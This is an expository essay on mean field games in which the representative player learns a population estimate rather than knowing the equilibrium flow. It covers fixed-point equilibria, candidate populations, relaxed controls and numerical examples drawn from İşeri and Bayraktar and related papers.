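# Mean field games with a learning representative player: one player's estimates as a model of an infinite population

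## What is a mean field game, and whom does the representative player represent?

A mean field game is a mathematical model of a very large number of similar decision-makers, each of whom responds to what the crowd does but is too small to change it. Commuters choosing a route are a common example. Each driver wants to avoid the congestion that the other drivers create, but one car makes no difference to it. Researchers have applied such models to crowd movement, electricity networks, epidemics, opinion formation and financial markets.

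Mean field games are solvable because the theorist follows one *representative player*, who faces the distribution of all the others, instead of following everyone. In the standard version, this player knows the rules of the game and how the others will move. *The Learning Approach to Games* (İşeri and Bayraktar, 2025) keeps the representative player but makes it learn about the others.

### From N players to a distribution

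Take N players and give them all the same problem. Time runs in steps 0, 1, …, T, and T is the *horizon*. At each step a player is in some *state* x, which might be a position on a map, a stock of goods, or simply "healthy" or "infected". The player picks an *action* a, and chance then moves it to a new state y with *transition probability* p(t, x, μ, a; y). Here μ is the *population distribution*, the share of players in each state at that moment. Before the horizon the player collects a running payoff F(t, x, μ, a) at every step, and at the horizon it collects an end payoff φ(x, μ). A *control* α is a rule that gives an action for each time, own state and population distribution. The player looks for the control with the highest expected total

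$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\phi(X_T,\mu_T)+\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}F\big(t,X_t,\mu_t,\alpha(t,X_t,\mu_t)\big)\Big].$$

This set-up imposes two strong restrictions. All players share the same p, F and φ, and the others affect a player only through μ, so it matters how many players are in each state but not who they are.

Even so, the finite game is hard to analyze. Thirty players and two places already allow more than a billion arrangements. Tracking only the number of players in each place reduces these to 31, but that number still changes at random, and each player's best control depends on everyone else's. Huang, Malhamé and Caines (2006), who approached the problem from control engineering, objected in *Large Population Stochastic Dynamic Games* that the usual equilibrium analysis would require every player to know the states and parameters of all the others.

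Letting N grow removes the randomness. Suppose each player tosses a fair coin to choose between two places. The share in either place is then one half on average, with a standard deviation of 1/(2√N). That is five percentage points for a hundred players, half a point for ten thousand, and a twentieth of a point for a million. In the limit the share is exactly one half. The same averaging works at every step of a longer game, provided that the players' luck is independent (a storm that hits everybody at once does not average out). So if all players start from the distribution μ₀ and use the same control α, the population moves by a deterministic rule:

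$$\mu_{t+1}(y)=\sum_x \mu_t(x)\,p\big(t,x,\mu_t,\alpha(t,x,\mu_t);y\big).$$

Each state's share of players splits among the next states according to the transition probabilities, and the arrivals at each state add up to its new share. The resulting sequence μ₀, μ₁, …, μ_T is the *population flow*. One player has zero weight in the flow, so the representative player can ignore its own effect on it, which is only approximately right in a finite game.

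Physicists had long treated large systems of particles this way, replacing the individual forces on each particle with one averaged field. Lasry and Lions (2007), in *Mean field games*, took the name from this analogy with statistical mechanics. Huang and colleagues independently arrived at the same construction at about the same time and called it the Nash certainty equivalence principle. The literature now credits both groups. Unlike particles, which react to the current field, players plan ahead and therefore react to the future field. This difference matters for everything that follows.

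### The equilibrium as a fixed point

Huang and colleagues solved the game in two steps, and their two steps are still the definition.

Start by fixing a population flow, any flow at all, and treat it as something given from outside, like a timetable. Against a fixed flow the representative player has an ordinary one-person decision problem, which it can solve backwards from the horizon. The value of ending in state x is V_T(x) = φ(x, μ_T). One step earlier the player weighs the immediate payoff against the value of where it is likely to land, and so on back to the start:

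$$V_t(x)=\max_a\Big\{F(t,x,\mu_t,a)+\sum_y p(t,x,\mu_t,a;y)\,V_{t+1}(y)\Big\}.$$

The maximising actions form an optimal control. Because the whole flow is fixed in advance, this control depends only on time and the player's own state.

If everyone then uses that control, running the population rule forwards from μ₀ produces a flow. The game is solved if this is the flow the calculation began with. Otherwise, the player has optimised against a flow that the population does not produce.

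Write BR(μ) for the set of best controls against the flow μ, and M(α) for the flow that results when all use α. A *mean field equilibrium* is a pair (α*, μ*) with

$$\alpha^*\in \mathrm{BR}(\mu^*)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \mu^*=M(\alpha^*).$$

A mean field equilibrium is a fixed point because, if every player responds optimally and in the same way to the population flow μ*, the resulting flow is again μ*. Elie, Pérolat and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence of Model Free Learning in Mean Field Games*, call the two conditions "agent rationality" and "population consistency". As Makkar, Unger and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Scaling Reinforcement Learning to Massive Populations*, all the game theory is in the consistency condition, because responding to a fixed flow involves no strategic interaction.

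The two conditions must be solved together, because the backward calculation depends on the flow and the forward calculation depends on the control. The existence of a solution therefore requires proof. Makkar and colleagues prove that one exists for games with finitely many states, actions and steps, provided that payoffs and transitions vary continuously with the population and that players may randomise.

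If payoffs and transitions respond smoothly to the population, the equilibrium of the infinite game approximates an equilibrium of a large finite game. When N players all adopt the equilibrium control, none of them can gain much by switching. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, puts the possible gain at the order of 1/√N, which is 0.1 for a hundred players and 0.01 for ten thousand, before multiplying by a constant that depends on the game. This guarantees almost nothing for a game with only a dozen players.

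### A game with two places

Let there be two places, 0 and 1, and a single move. Each player's action a is the probability with which it ends up in place 1, anywhere from 0 to 1. Everyone prefers the emptier place: the payoff is minus the share of the population found where the player lands. If a share m of the population goes to place 1, a player who chooses a can expect

$$-a\,m-(1-a)(1-m)=-(1-m)+a\,(1-2m).$$

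The best action depends only on the sign of 1 − 2m. It is a = 1 when m is below one half and a = 0 when m is above one half. When m is exactly one half, every action yields −½.

The player's forecast must also be consistent, meaning that it matches the share that results when everyone acts on it. If everyone uses a, the share in place 1 is m = a. If the player forecasts m = 0.3, it goes to place 1, and so does everybody else, which makes the true share 1. If it forecasts m = 1, everybody goes to place 0, and the true share is 0. The only consistent forecast is m = ½, with everyone choosing a = ½. Half the population then ends up in each place, and nobody could have done better by choosing otherwise.

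At equilibrium the player is indifferent between all its actions, so its own decision problem gives it no reason to toss a fair coin. The probability ½ comes entirely from the requirement that the crowd match the forecast. Garrido-Merchán describes the search for an equilibrium as a loop (solve, roll out, repeat) and warns that the loop may not settle. Here, unless the starting forecast is one half, the loop alternates forever between "everyone in 0" and "everyone in 1" and never reaches the equilibrium.

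That the game has only one equilibrium is no accident. Lasry and Lions found a condition under which this must be so, and it holds when players dislike crowds. In the form that Elie and colleagues use, one takes two different population distributions μ and μ′, multiplies the change in payoff in each state by the change in the share of players there, and requires the sum to be negative:

$$\sum_x\big[\phi(x,\mu)-\phi(x,\mu')\big]\big[\mu(x)-\mu'(x)\big]<0.$$

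In the two-place game, φ(x, μ) = −μ(x), and the sum is −2(m − m′)², which is negative whenever the distributions differ. Reversing the sign of the payoff, so that people prefer the more crowded place, makes the sum positive. The game then has three equilibria: everyone in place 0, everyone in place 1, and an even split.

### Who the representative player is

*Learning in Mean Field Games*, a survey by Laurière, Perrin and colleagues (2024), describes the representative player as one sampled from the population's distribution, rather than the average player that "representative" and "mean field" may suggest. The player starts in a state drawn at random from μ₀, uses the common control, and is subject to its own random shocks. At equilibrium, the probability that this player is in state x at time t is μ_t(x), which is also the share of the population in that state.

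So a population of identical players can occupy many states at once. The players have the same rules, the same aims and, in the simplest case, the same control, but they differ in their starting states and the random shocks they receive. In the two-place game, everyone does the same thing, yet half the population is in each place. The average position is ½, which is not one of the two places. Elie and colleagues stress that in the general model, too, the mean field is the full distribution and the average state is no substitute for it.

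An example from İşeri and Bayraktar shows that averaging misleads about controls as well as states. Their game also has two places and players who avoid the majority, but the payoff now depends on the action itself, through an added term a² + a. The expected payoff is

$$2m^2-4ma+a^2+a.$$

The best action is still 1 when m < ½ and still 0 when m > ½. At m = ½ the payoff becomes ½ − a + a², so a player who commits to either place gets ½, while a player who picks a = ½ gets ¼, the lowest possible payoff. The fair coin that solved the simpler game is therefore no longer optimal, and no equilibrium exists in which all players use the same action. There is an equilibrium in which half the players choose 0 for certain and the other half choose 1, which İşeri and Bayraktar call a *relaxed equilibrium*. One can also picture every player drawing one of the two actions at random and then committing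 to it. The average action in this population is ½, which no player takes and which would be the worst choice for any of them. A model built around an average player would therefore misrepresent the game, whereas a player drawn at random from the population is always a real member of it, with a control that is optimal for that member.

A single representative player is enough only when all players face the same problem. Huang and colleagues allow for several classes of players with different dynamics, and they give each class its own representative and its own distribution. The classes affect one another in proportion to their size.

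The representative player does not act in the common interest, either. Garrido-Merchán gives a classic example with two roads. Travel time on the first road equals the fraction of all drivers who are on it, and travel time on the second is always 1. The first road is never slower, so at equilibrium everyone takes it and has a travel time of 1. A planner would send half the drivers each way and reduce the average to 0.75. The representative driver has no reason to avoid the first road, because its own car does not lengthen anyone's journey.

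Economists had studied games with a continuum of players since the 1960s, usually by labeling each player with a number between 0 and 1. According to Laurière and colleagues, the main simplification in mean field games is to drop these labels. One player and one distribution are then enough, and mathematicians avoid the technical difficulty of defining uncountably many independent random events.

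### What the player knows

Most of this literature, as Elie and colleagues remark, considers players with full information about the rules, the rewards and the movement of the population. The player needs to know how the population will change as well as its current state, because, as Huang and colleagues note, the best control at any moment depends on the population's flow over the entire period. For example, someone walking towards a half-empty place needs to know how full it will be when they arrive. Makkar and colleagues prove that two populations can look the same today and diverge tomorrow, so that the same action in the same state has a different value in each.

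Could the player work out the flow from the rules? It could, if the game has one equilibrium and if the player can count on everyone else to reason to the same result. In the game where people enjoy company, it could know every rule and still have no idea where to go. The standard model passes over this difficulty by assuming that the forecast is correct, an assumption economists call rational expectations. In this *known-parameter model*, then, the representative player observes its own state as it goes along, needs no information about any particular other player, and knows the following from the start:

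- the possible states and actions, and the initial population distribution μ₀;
- the horizon T;
- the transition probabilities p, including how they depend on the population;
- the running payoffs F and the end payoff φ;
- the equilibrium population flow μ₀, μ₁, …, μ_T, at every date up to the horizon.

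## What changes when the player has to estimate the population instead of knowing it?

The equilibrium population flow is the hardest thing to obtain in practice of all that the known-parameter model gives its player. A trader can look up the rules of an exchange but not what the other traders plan to do. İşeri and Bayraktar instead have the player estimate the flow. They reach this version of the mean field game from a more general account of what a player is.

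### What a player consists of

The account starts from a swarm of self-driving cars in a city. Equilibrium analysis can tell a traffic engineer how densely the cars will fill each street, but it gives the programmer of a single car no procedure for choosing a route. İşeri and Bayraktar want a definition that the programmer could use. Their player consists of observations 𝒪, one or more learning algorithms 𝔏₁, …, 𝔏ₖ, and a behaviour Υ, which fit together like this:

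$${}^{n}\Upsilon=\Upsilon\big(\mathfrak{L}_1({}^{n}\mathcal{O}),\dots,\mathfrak{L}_k({}^{n}\mathcal{O})\big).$$

The player's age, n, is counted in rounds of experience, and ⁿ𝒪 is the record of what it has observed so far. Each learning algorithm turns the record into one estimate. The behaviour turns the estimates into a plan, which gives the probability of each course of action in each situation.

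In repeated play, a player's estimates affect their choices, and the results of those choices change their estimates. Suppose a commuter spends forty minutes in the tunnel. The commuter adds this trip to their record, raises their estimate of how many people use the tunnel, and takes the bridge the next morning. The other drivers are also revising their estimates, so the traffic that the commuter is trying to learn about keeps changing.

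The definition excludes almost nothing. Even a program that always plays rock in rock-paper-scissors counts as a player, with a learning algorithm that returns the same answer whatever its record. İşeri and Bayraktar made the definition this broad to cover every design of player in the literature, but it yields no predictions without further conditions on the observations, the algorithms or the behaviour.

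For games in which each player has its own model, they let a player estimate six things. Chess is their running example.

- The horizon T̂ is how many steps ahead the player looks. It can vary with the state, as a good chess player sees further in an endgame than in the middle of the game.
- The transition probabilities p̂ give the chance of each next state. In chess they are trivial, because a piece goes where the player puts it.
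- The others' controls Γ̂ may depend on the player's own control, because opponents react.
- The running payoffs F̂ are what the player gains or loses along the way.
- The state values φ̂ measure how good it is to be in the state where the look-ahead stops. Chess players use rules of thumb for this, such as counting a queen as nine pawns.
- The player's own best policy π̂ needs estimating because an exact search soon becomes impossible. In an experiment on balancing a pole on a cart, with two actions and a horizon of eight steps, İşeri and Bayraktar could check all 256 sequences of actions. Thirty steps would make more than a billion.

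In the known-parameter model, the game ends at T and the player receives the end payoff φ. A learning player usually stops looking ahead long before the game ends, so the state values φ̂ have to summarise everything that might happen afterwards.

İşeri and Bayraktar also make F̂ and φ̂ random, to represent a player who is unsure what an outcome is worth to it. In their example, a person with a favourite dish hears about a new one. Suppose the favourite is worth 7 and the new dish is equally likely to be worth 3 or 9. Someone who compares averages, 7 against 6, always orders the favourite. Someone who picks one of the two possible values at random, then orders the dish that looks better, tries the new dish half the time and soon learns which value was right. Statisticians call this method Thompson sampling. A player can also turn the sampling off, and İşeri and Bayraktar say that a surgeon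 should, because picking an unlikely procedure at random would be unethical.

The model can also include an estimate of the best result the player could hope for. The player is "desperate" if none of the values it considers possible exceeds this estimate, and "euphoric" if all of them do. A desperate player either lowers the estimate or starts to value actions it has hardly tried.

### Leaving only the population unknown

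The representative player in a mean field game stands for everybody, so infinitely many others share its estimates. If it can be wrong about the payoffs, so can they, and it would have to estimate their mistakes to forecast their actions. İşeri and Bayraktar avoid this difficulty in their *stated mean field game*, where the player knows the horizon, the transitions, the payoffs and the current population distribution μ, and can compute an optimal control exactly. So it knows how the others are distributed and what their payoffs are, but not which controls they will use.

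The remaining object to learn is the *population estimate* Γ̂, an element of 𝒫(𝒫(𝕊 × 𝒜)), where 𝕊 is the set of states, 𝒜 is the set of controls, and 𝒫(X) is the set of probability distributions on X. A pair in 𝕊 × 𝒜 describes one player by its present state and the control it follows. A distribution over such pairs describes a whole population and is called a *candidate population* Ξ. Γ̂ is a distribution over these candidates, because the player does not know which of them is the real population.

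Take two places again, with 60% of the players now in place 0 and 40% in place 1, and allow two controls: "stay", which means remaining in the same place at every step, and "switch", which means changing places at every step. Four of the possible candidate populations are these:

| Candidate | In 0, stay | In 0, switch | In 1, stay | In 1, switch | In place 1 after one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
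| A | 60% | 0% | 40% | 0% | 40% |
| B | 0% | 60% | 0% | 40% | 60% |
| C | 36% | 24% | 24% | 16% | 48% |
| D | 60% | 0% | 0% | 40% | 0% |

All four are consistent with the 60–40 split between the places, which the player knows. C and D also have the same mix of controls, 60% stay and 40% switch, yet after one step 48% of the population is in place 1 in C and nobody is there in D. The player therefore needs the joint distribution of states and controls, since the two separate distributions do not determine where people go. To forecast further ahead, the player also needs to know whole controls, not just the next action. In D everyone is in place 0 after one step, but 40% of them are "switch" players who will return to place 1 on the next step.

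Now suppose Γ̂ assigns probability 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B. The player then believes that everyone will do the same thing, and that they will probably stay. On average it expects 48% of the population in place 1. C also produces a share of 48%, but with certainty, whereas under Γ̂ the share will be either 40% or 60%. If place 1 has room for half the population, a player who is sure of C expects no overcrowding, while a player with this Γ̂ sees a 40% chance of it. A single layer of probabilities could not distinguish a mixed population from one that the player is unsure about.

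The inner layer is older than the learning model. In *Set Values for Mean Field Games*, Iseri and Zhang (2021) used the same kind of joint distribution for a game whose rules everyone knows (Iseri is the İşeri of the learning paper). They needed it because two players in the same state of a finite game may choose different controls, and this can remain true as the number of players grows. They proved that this description yields the same set of equilibrium values as the more usual one, in which all players use the same randomised control. To convert the joint distribution into a randomised control, one takes the fraction of players with the same history who choose each action. To convert a randomised control into a joint distribution, one lets every player draw all its actions in advance. Over one step, for instance, candidate C produces the same flow as a population in which everyone stays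 with probability 0.6.

İşeri and Bayraktar add the outer layer, which other models of learning omit. In *Learning controls in mean field games* (Meynard, 2026), players see one another's actions and learn a single control for the whole population. After every round, they shift this control part of the way towards the latest best response. If they believed that everyone moves left and the new best response is to move right at the same speed, a shift of one half produces the belief that everyone stands still. With Γ̂, the player could instead keep both possibilities and give each a probability of one half.

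İşeri and Bayraktar's intended application is a trader who must sell off a portfolio. Other people may have the same problem, and if they all sell at once the price will fall, which the trader would miss by treating the market price as something that moves by itself. İşeri and Bayraktar suggest that a trader with no information about these people can, as a first approximation, imagine a distribution of others who face exactly the same problem.

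Suppose the trader has 10,000 shares to sell by the end of the day. The state is the number of shares still unsold, and a control is a rule for how many to sell each hour. One candidate population sells everything in the first hour, and another sells evenly throughout the day. If the price tends to recover after a rush, the trader should wait when an early rush is likely, and the population estimate gives that likelihood. The example does not fit the stated game perfectly, because that game gives the player μ, which here means how many shares everybody else still holds. A trader with no information about the others would have to assume μ as well, perhaps by supposing that everyone started with 10,000 shares.

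### The three models side by side

The stated game reduces to the known-parameter model if Γ̂ puts all its weight on one candidate and the population behaves like that candidate. Replacing more of the known quantities with estimates leads to the full learning player.

| | Known-parameter model | Stated mean field game | Everything estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon | known, T | known, T | estimated, T̂; may vary with the state |
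| Transition probabilities | known, p | known, p | estimated, p̂ |
| Running payoffs | known, F | known, F | estimated, F̂; random |
| End payoff or state value | known, φ | known, φ | estimated, φ̂; random |
| Where the others are now | known, μ | known, μ | whatever the observations reveal |
| What the others will do | known, through the equilibrium flow | estimated, Γ̂ | estimated, Γ̂; may depend on the player's own control |
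| The player's best control | computed exactly | computed exactly, given Γ̂ | estimated, π̂ |
| Source of observations | none needed | the player's own reasoning | play against others |
| Solution | mean field equilibrium | uncertain equilibrium | uncertain equilibrium |

An *uncertain equilibrium* is, roughly, a behaviour that keeps recurring as the player learns, while the player does nearly the best it can according to its own estimates. İşeri and Bayraktar work out the last column for players they model individually, but only the middle column for an infinite population.

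In every column the player ranks its controls by an expected total J, which İşeri and Bayraktar usually call a cost and then maximise, although they speak of minimising in one passage about a simulation. Iseri and Zhang, in almost the same notation, call J a cost and do minimise it. İşeri and Bayraktar's results hold only if J is a payoff, so a reader who takes "cost" literally and minimises J will get different equilibria. In their two-place game, a player who chooses a when a share m of the population goes to place 1 gets 2m² − 4ma + a² + a. When players maximise this, there is no equilibrium in which they all use the same action. If they minimised it, the best action would be 2m − ½ (or the nearest value between 0 and 1), and there would be three such equilibria, at 0, ½ and 1.

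### Why model the player at all?

Rock-paper-scissors is one of the examples İşeri and Bayraktar use to argue against relying on equilibrium alone. The game has a single Nash equilibrium, in which each player chooses every move with probability one third. This strategy breaks even on average against any opponent, however good or bad. Billings, who organised a computer tournament for the game, refused to accept the strategy as an entry because it cannot exploit anyone and so was certain to finish in the middle of the field (*RoShamBo Programming Competition*, 1999).

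The programs in those tournaments had many weaknesses that a learner could exploit. *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reuses 43 of them, 25 entries and 18 "seed" programs. One always plays rock. Another plays scissors 60% of the time and the other two moves 20% each, so an opponent who always plays rock wins 60% of the rounds, loses 20% and gains an average of 0.4 points per round. The entrants knew in advance that there would be weak opponents. Iocaine, one of the more inventive programs, ran several predictors at once, including counts of past moves and searches for repeated patterns over six different lengths of history, and then played whichever approach had done best so far. It is a player in İşeri and Bayraktar's sense because it has a record, several learning algorithms and a behaviour that chooses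 among their results.

How much a learner gains depends on what it estimates. In an example from *Nonparametric Strategy Test* (2023), an opponent plays rock 25 times, paper 60 times and scissors 15 times in a hundred rounds. If those frequencies persist, always playing scissors earns 0.35 points per round, compared with zero for equilibrium play. But an opponent who cycles through rock, paper and scissors in a fixed order plays each move equally often. A learner that only counts moves would mistake this opponent for an equilibrium player, even though it could win every round by tracking the order.

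Learning also carries a risk. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026) points out that a program can beat most of the field and still be badly exploitable by one opponent, which cannot happen to the random strategy. The tournaments therefore support only the claim that modeling opponents helps when some of them are predictable. Equilibrium play is still reasonable for someone who expects strong opponents and wants a guarantee.

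In another of İşeri and Bayraktar's games, a follower tries to catch a leader. There are two places, 0 and 1, and each player chooses its probability of ending up in place 1. The follower loses a dollar whenever the two are in different places. The leader loses a dollar whenever the follower is in place 1, but earns c times its own probability of going there. In the single-round equilibrium, both choose probability 1, because the leader always gains by raising its own probability and the follower does best by matching it. With c = 0.2, the leader gets −0.8. If both had gone to place 0, the leader would have got 0 and the follower would have been just as well off.

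Over many rounds the leader can do better if the follower learns from what it sees. A follower who has estimated the leader's probability correctly will stay in place 0 as long as that probability is below one half. The leader can therefore raise the probability towards one half, earn almost 0.1 per round, and lower it when the follower starts to appear in place 1. İşeri and Bayraktar built both players from small neural networks to reproduce this shifting play. A leader who gets stuck at the one-round equilibrium becomes what they call "desperate" and starts trying other actions.

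Game theorists can answer this with repeated games, which have many more equilibria than single rounds do, including some that keep both players in place 0. İşeri and Bayraktar reply that the theory then allows almost any outcome, and that it relies on players being certain of each other's actions into the indefinite future. Their objection is fair if the aim is to predict what the players will do. The simulation is weaker support, because they tuned the networks by hand until the play looked as they expected. It shows that such players can exist, but gives little evidence of how common they are.

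They also concede that Nash equilibrium is the right tool for a central planner who announces policies, such as environmental rules, traffic measures or a public health programme. The planner needs to know whether a policy will hold up when everyone follows their own interests, and modelling how each person learns would make no sense for that purpose.

### How much of the learning player is left

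A learning representative player should therefore be useful to someone inside the game, such as the trader. The stated game gives the trader a procedure that does not require knowing the equilibrium flow. The trader guesses what the others will do, works out the best response, and reasons that the others, being identical, may well reach the same response. The trader then treats this conclusion as an observation and revises Γ̂.

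The trader could do all of this before the market opens, because none of it uses observations of the market. If the other sellers are slower or are selling for different reasons, Γ̂ will never reflect that. İşeri and Bayraktar also offer a second interpretation, which they regard as equivalent: infinitely many such players actually play the game and observe the distribution. But the two interpretations agree only because all the players are the same. A single learner among players who think differently would observe a population that its own reasoning could not have produced.

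The same assumption removes most of the benefits that learning had in the two-player games. A tournament program benefits from opponents who are more predictable than it is, but the representative player faces only copies of itself. The leader benefits from influencing the follower, but in the stated game Γ̂ does not depend on the player's own control, because one player has no weight in the population. The player also has no reason to explore, because the payoffs are certain.

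The player gains a way to act when the rules allow more than one outcome. In the game where people prefer the more crowded place, the modeller of the known-parameter version has to specify which of the three equilibria the player expects. Iseri and Zhang study the values of all the equilibria of such games together and leave open how to choose among them. A player with a population estimate can choose by comparing expected payoffs. If it gives probability w to "everyone goes to place 1" and 1 − w to "everyone goes to place 0", it expects a payoff of w in place 1 and 1 − w in place 0, so it goes to place 1 whenever w is above one half. When all players have the same w, they all go to the same place and find the company they wanted. This common starting guess is an unexplained assumption of the stated game. If half the players began with w = 0.6 and the other half with w = 0.4, the population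 would split evenly between the two places, an outcome to which no player had given any probability.

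## How does an estimate of the population become a forecast and a value?

A candidate population gives the players' present states and controls, but the representative player also needs to know how crowded each state will be later. İşeri and Bayraktar therefore compute a population flow for each candidate, then the expected payoff of a control against that flow. They average these payoffs using the probabilities in the population estimate Γ̂.

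### From a candidate population to a flow

Let Ξ_s(x, α) be the share of all players who are in state x at time s and follow control α. Adding up over the controls gives the population distribution, μ_s(x) = Σ_α Ξ_s(x, α). As in the known-parameter model, each group of players splits among the next states, and its members take their control with them:

$$\Xi_{s+1}(y,\alpha)=\sum_x \Xi_s(x,\alpha)\,p\big(s,x,\mu_s,\alpha(s,x,\mu_s);y\big).$$

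İşeri and Bayraktar write an integral instead of a sum, to allow for infinitely many states. They integrate over the states available at the starting time t, which must be a slip. Ξ_s describes the players at time s, so the integral should run over the states available then. The slip makes no difference if the same states are available at all times.

Suppose there are two states, 0 and 1, and 80% of the players are in state 1. An "avoider" in state 1 leaves with probability equal to the share of the population currently there, and an avoider in state 0 moves to state 1 with probability 0.2. A "stayer" never moves. If everybody is an avoider, a share m in state 1 turns into

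$$m' = m(1-m)+0.2\,(1-m),$$

so the share goes from 0.8 to 0.2, then to 0.32 and 0.354, and eventually settles near 0.358. If everybody is a stayer, it remains at 0.8.

These two populations are *homogeneous*, meaning that all players use the same control. In a *heterogeneous* population they use different ones. Let half of the players in each state be avoiders and the other half stayers. In the first step, 80% of the avoiders in state 1 leave it and 20% of those in state 0 enter it. The recursion gives these percentages of the whole population:

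| Step | Avoiders in 1 | Avoiders in 0 | Stayers in 1 | Stayers in 0 | Everyone in 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 10 | 40 | 10 | 80 |
| 1 | 10 | 40 | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| 2 | 13 | 37 | 40 | 10 | 53 |
| 3 | 13.5 | 36.5 | 40 | 10 | 53.5 |

At the start, players' states and controls are independent. One step later, avoiders make up one in five players in state 1 and four in five in state 0. A forecaster who remembered only that half the players are in state 1 and half are avoiders might assume an even mix in both states. The forecast for the next step would then be 42.5% instead of 53%, and later forecasts would keep falling towards 36%, as if there were no stayers. The player therefore has to update states and controls jointly at every step, even if they start out independent. For a homogeneous population, μ_s is enough, and the recursion reduces to the population rule of the known-parameter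 model.

In continuous time, the counterpart of the recursion is the Fokker-Planck equation, which physicists use for the density of drifting particles. For players on a line who choose a velocity α and are subject to individual noise of strength σ, the density m changes according to

$$\frac{\partial m}{\partial t}=\sigma\frac{\partial^2 m}{\partial x^2}-\frac{\partial(\alpha m)}{\partial x}.$$

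The last term moves players at their chosen speed, and the term with σ spreads them out. If players use different controls, each control needs its own density. Cardaliaguet and Hadikhanloo (2015), in *Learning in Mean Field Games: the Fictitious Play*, combine this equation with a backward equation for the value. In their model, the crowd affects players' objectives but not how they move once they have chosen their controls. The equation is therefore linear in m, so the density of a mixed population is the average of the separate densities. This averaging fails for the avoiders because they react to everybody in state 1, including the stayers.

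### Replacing many controls by one

Keeping track of every control soon becomes impractical, since two states, two actions and three steps already give 64 controls that depend on time and state. A *relaxed control* avoids the problem by assigning a probability distribution over actions, instead of a single action, to each time and state. *On the convergence of closed-loop Nash equilibria to the mean field game* (2018) notes that mathematicians value relaxed controls mainly for their compactness, which helps in proofs that take limits, but that they can also be read as the mixed strategies of game theory.

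For the half-and-half population, the relaxed control follows from the table. At step 0, half the players in state 1 are avoiders, who leave with probability 0.8, so a randomly chosen player in state 1 leaves with probability 0.4. At step 1, only a fifth are avoiders, and they leave with probability 0.5, so the overall probability is 0.1. The probability of entering state 1 from state 0 is 0.1 at step 0 and 0.16 at step 1. If everyone used these probabilities, the share in state 1 would again go from 0.8 to 0.5 and then to 0.53.

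The individual histories differ, however. About 42% of the original population spend all three steps in state 1, most of them stayers, but only about 38% would do so under the relaxed control. Iseri and Zhang prove that a relaxed control reproduces the histories too if it may depend on each player's past. For example, a player who has always been in state 1 is more likely to be a stayer and so should leave less often. They also prove that averaging over the pasts afterwards does not change the flow, so a player who needs only the flow can ignore the pasts.

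They leave open whether converting a population into a relaxed control and back always restores the original population. In this example it does not, because drawing every action separately produces players who act as stayers at one step and as avoiders at the next, and the original population had no such players.

Memory does matter when everyone must use the same control and may not randomise, as Iseri and Zhang show with an example. A fair coin first sends each player to state A or state B. Each player then picks a probability a, between 0.1 and 0.9, of ending up in A, and minimises a cost equal to a(1 − a) plus the final share of the population in A. One player cannot change that share, so each player minimises a(1 − a) by choosing 0.1 or 0.9. If the choice may depend only on the current state, the final share is 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9, and the equilibrium cost is 0.19, 0.59 or 0.99 respectively.

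Now suppose that the choice can also depend on where a player was before the coin toss, and that 30% were in A. If those players choose 0.1 and the others choose 0.9, the final share is 0.66 and everyone's cost is 0.75, which was impossible before. Here the players use their pasts to split into two groups. With relaxed controls, they can split in any proportion without memory, and every cost from 0.19 to 0.99 is an equilibrium cost. Iseri and Zhang prove more generally that memory adds no new equilibrium values once players may use relaxed controls, provided the rules of the game depend only on current states.

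The mean field game that describes a large finite game depends on whether players may choose different controls. If all N players must share one control, Iseri and Zhang find that the equilibrium values approach those of the homogeneous mean field game as N grows. If players may choose different controls, the values approach those of the game with relaxed controls, even though no player in the finite game randomises. The results require controls that vary smoothly with the population distribution. When controls may differ, the results limit only the average gain from switching, so some players may still do badly. If that average is at most 0.01, up to a tenth of the players might still gain 0.1 or more by switching.

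### The player's own chances and the value of a control

The representative player has no weight in the flow, so it can compute μ^Ξ for a candidate Ξ before deciding on its own control α̃. Its own state remains random and follows

$$\mathbb{P}(X_{s+1}=y\mid X_s=x)=p\big(s,x,\mu^{\Xi}_s,\tilde\alpha(s,x,\mu^{\Xi}_s);y\big).$$

The player follows the same transition probabilities as the population but uses its own control. Suppose the player is in state 1 and behaves as an avoider. Its probability of being in state 1 three steps later is 0.354 if the others are all avoiders, 0.270 if they are half avoiders and half stayers, and 0.2 if they are all stayers.

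Let J(Ξ; α̃) be the expected total payoff along this random path, with the population moving according to μ^Ξ. The value of the control under the population estimate is then

$$J(\tilde\alpha)=\sum_{\Xi}\hat\Gamma(\Xi)\,J(\Xi;\tilde\alpha),$$

with an integral in place of the sum if there are infinitely many candidates.

Suppose a player in state 1 can move wherever it likes, and at each of the next three steps it loses an amount equal to the share of the population in its own state. It thinks "all avoiders" and "all stayers" are equally likely. If it remains in state 1, it loses a total of 0.87 if the others are avoiders and 2.40 if they are stayers, an average of 1.64. If it moves to state 0 for good, it loses 2.13 if they are avoiders and 0.60 if they are stayers, an average of 1.36. So the player moves, although it will lose more than if it had remained if the others turn out to be avoiders.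 It would need to be at least 59% sure of avoiders to prefer remaining in state 1 throughout.

### Being unsure about the crowd is different from facing a mixed crowd

A player who thinks the population is equally likely to be all avoiders or all stayers expects shares of 0.5, 0.56 and 0.577 in state 1 over the next three steps. If the population is actually half avoiders and half stayers, the shares are 0.5, 0.53 and 0.535. The first shares are equal because avoiders react to the same initial 80% in both cases. At the second step, avoiders in the mixed population see half of all players in state 1 and leave it with probability 0.5. In a population of only avoiders, they would see 20% there and leave with probability 0.2.

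At the second step the share will in fact be 0.32 or 0.8, never the expected 0.56. Such doubt can reverse a decision even when the game lasts only one step. Let the player choose an action a between 0 and 1 and receive

$$a\,(0.3-m^2),$$

where m is the share of the population in some crowded place. One could think of a as the time spent there, with crowding that gets worse faster than the crowd grows. Suppose the player thinks m = 0 and m = 1 equally likely. Each unit of a earns 0.3 in the first case and −0.7 in the second, an average of −0.2, so the player should choose a = 0. If it replaces the two possibilities by their average, m = 0.5, each unit seems to earn 0.3 − 0.25 = 0.05, and a = 1 looks best.

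The two answers differ by 0.25, which is the variance of m, because the average of m² equals the square of the average plus the variance. If m is 1 with probability w and 0 otherwise, averaging the payoffs favours a = 1 when w is below 0.3, while averaging the populations favours it when w is below 0.548.

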